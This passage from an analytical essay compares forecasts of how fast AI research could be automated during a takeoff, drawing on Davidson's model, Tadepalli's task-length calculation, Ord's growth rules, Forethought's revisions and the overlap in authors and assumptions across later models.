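Tadepalli doesn't calculate a takeoff length for AI research, but the same inputs give a rough one. The length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In the baseline, each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The share of work that only people can do then falls from 80% to 5% in about three doublings, or 1.1 years. Across Tadepalli's range for the distribution of task lengths, this takes between 0.8 and 2.8 years.

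Davidson's median for research tasks is 4.3 years, but his interval ends at 100% automation, which Tadepalli's formula never reaches. The shorter figure also depends on counting a task as automated when AI succeeds half the time, and on treating METR's 96 test tasks as representative of research. Tasks that are long because they are poorly defined may take longer to automate than the trend suggests. Still, this calculation uses neither brain comparisons nor Davidson's effective FLOP gap, and it provides no evidence that three years is too short for AI research.

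Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI algorithms, from the broad ones that most paid work requires. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones keeping up. In Davidson's model, both depend on the same effective compute, with somewhat lower thresholds for research, so AI can't improve rapidly at one while stalling at the other. If narrow capabilities did improve much faster than broad ones, takeoff might be short inside AI companies and long in the rest of the economy.

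Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. They estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, a ten-point rise multiplies productivity by 2.4, short of the required 4. They call the calculation rough and think the gain per point has been rising.

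Falling short of self-sustaining acceleration today doesn't contradict a three-year takeoff. Self-sustaining acceleration means progress speeds up with no growth in compute or human labour, but both keep growing throughout Davidson's model.

### How fast the cycle can turn

Ord distinguished growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that is merely faster than exponential. That distinction may matter little for a takeoff of limited size.

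For example, suppose technology, *A*, initially improves tenfold a year and has four orders of magnitude to go.

| Rule for improvement | Reaches infinity at a finite date | Time to cross four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth rate | No | 4 years |
| Proportional to A^(7/6), as at r = 1.2 and λ = 1 | Yes | 2 years |
| A × log(A), starting from A = 10 | No | 1.6 years |

The last rule never produces a singularity but crosses the gap soonest. The exact time depends on the starting value of *A*, so the example isn't evidence for one equation over another. It does show that someone can reject a singularity and still expect a short takeoff.

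The length of each development cycle sets a firmer limit. Ord argues that a period of explosive growth would probably end when developers can no longer shorten the cycle. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026) finds the same limit in a separate model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In this model, cycle length limits the acceleration once research is fast enough. The model also shows that if several developers share improvements, the field as a whole can accelerate even when no single company could do so alone.

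Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more. If every advance needed a new three-month run, a three-year takeoff would fit 12 runs in sequence, and each would have to increase effective compute about 2.2-fold to cross four orders of magnitude. A one-year takeoff would fit only four runs, each with a tenfold increase. The length of training runs is therefore a weak objection to Davidson's median, but a much stronger one to his 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, unless the effective compute gap is narrow or developers can keep improving systems between runs.

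### What Davidson has revised

In 2023 Davidson estimated about a 65% chance of a temporary software-only singularity. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that software feedback sustains acceleration by itself. The corresponding figures are about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for chip production. Davidson now works at Forethought, so the lower software estimate may reflect a slightly more cautious view, but lasting acceleration is also harder to achieve than temporary acceleration.

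The feedback loops have also changed. In the 2023 slides, AI attracted investment, improved chips and improved algorithms. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separates the loops into software, chip technology and chip production. This division makes it easier to ask what happens if one loop fails, a question that the single 2023 simulation obscured.

His concession about the limits of software widens the range of possible outcomes after AGI, and in the 2026 economic model explosive growth depends less on software alone. None of these revisions replaces the 2023 estimate of how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to 100%.

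### Shared authors and equations

Several of the later models come from people who worked on the first one or from their close colleagues.

| Later model | People in common | Assumptions or data in common |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Epoch AI also coded the 2023 model | Effective compute, similar substitution between tasks |
| AI Futures Project | Kokotajlo wrote most of the framework summary in Davidson's January 2023 post | Effective compute, ideas getting harder to find |
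| Forethought | Davidson | Returns to software research |
| Davidson and colleagues | Davidson | Semi-endogenous growth |
| Tadepalli | Davidson gave feedback | The same research equation, elasticity taken from GATE |
| Ord | Davidson took part in discussions | Starts from the same equation but questions its form |

The shared method of measurement is a bigger problem than shared authorship, which doesn't make a result wrong, or feedback from Davidson, which is a much weaker link than co-authorship. Tadepalli collects central estimates of software returns that range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. These estimates compare growth in efficiency with growth in research input. If researchers have undercounted that input, for example by leaving out the growing use of compute for experiments, all the estimates are too high. The agreement of five models on returns a little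 above 1 would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

The investment rule in *GATE* and METR's measurements of task length are the more independent checks. *GATE*'s rule makes an early AGI date less dependent on Davidson's spending assumptions, and METR's measurements support fast automation of at least the kinds of research work that METR can test. Neither measures how quickly AI will learn the hardest fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Those records would test the returns to AI research that most of these models now share.
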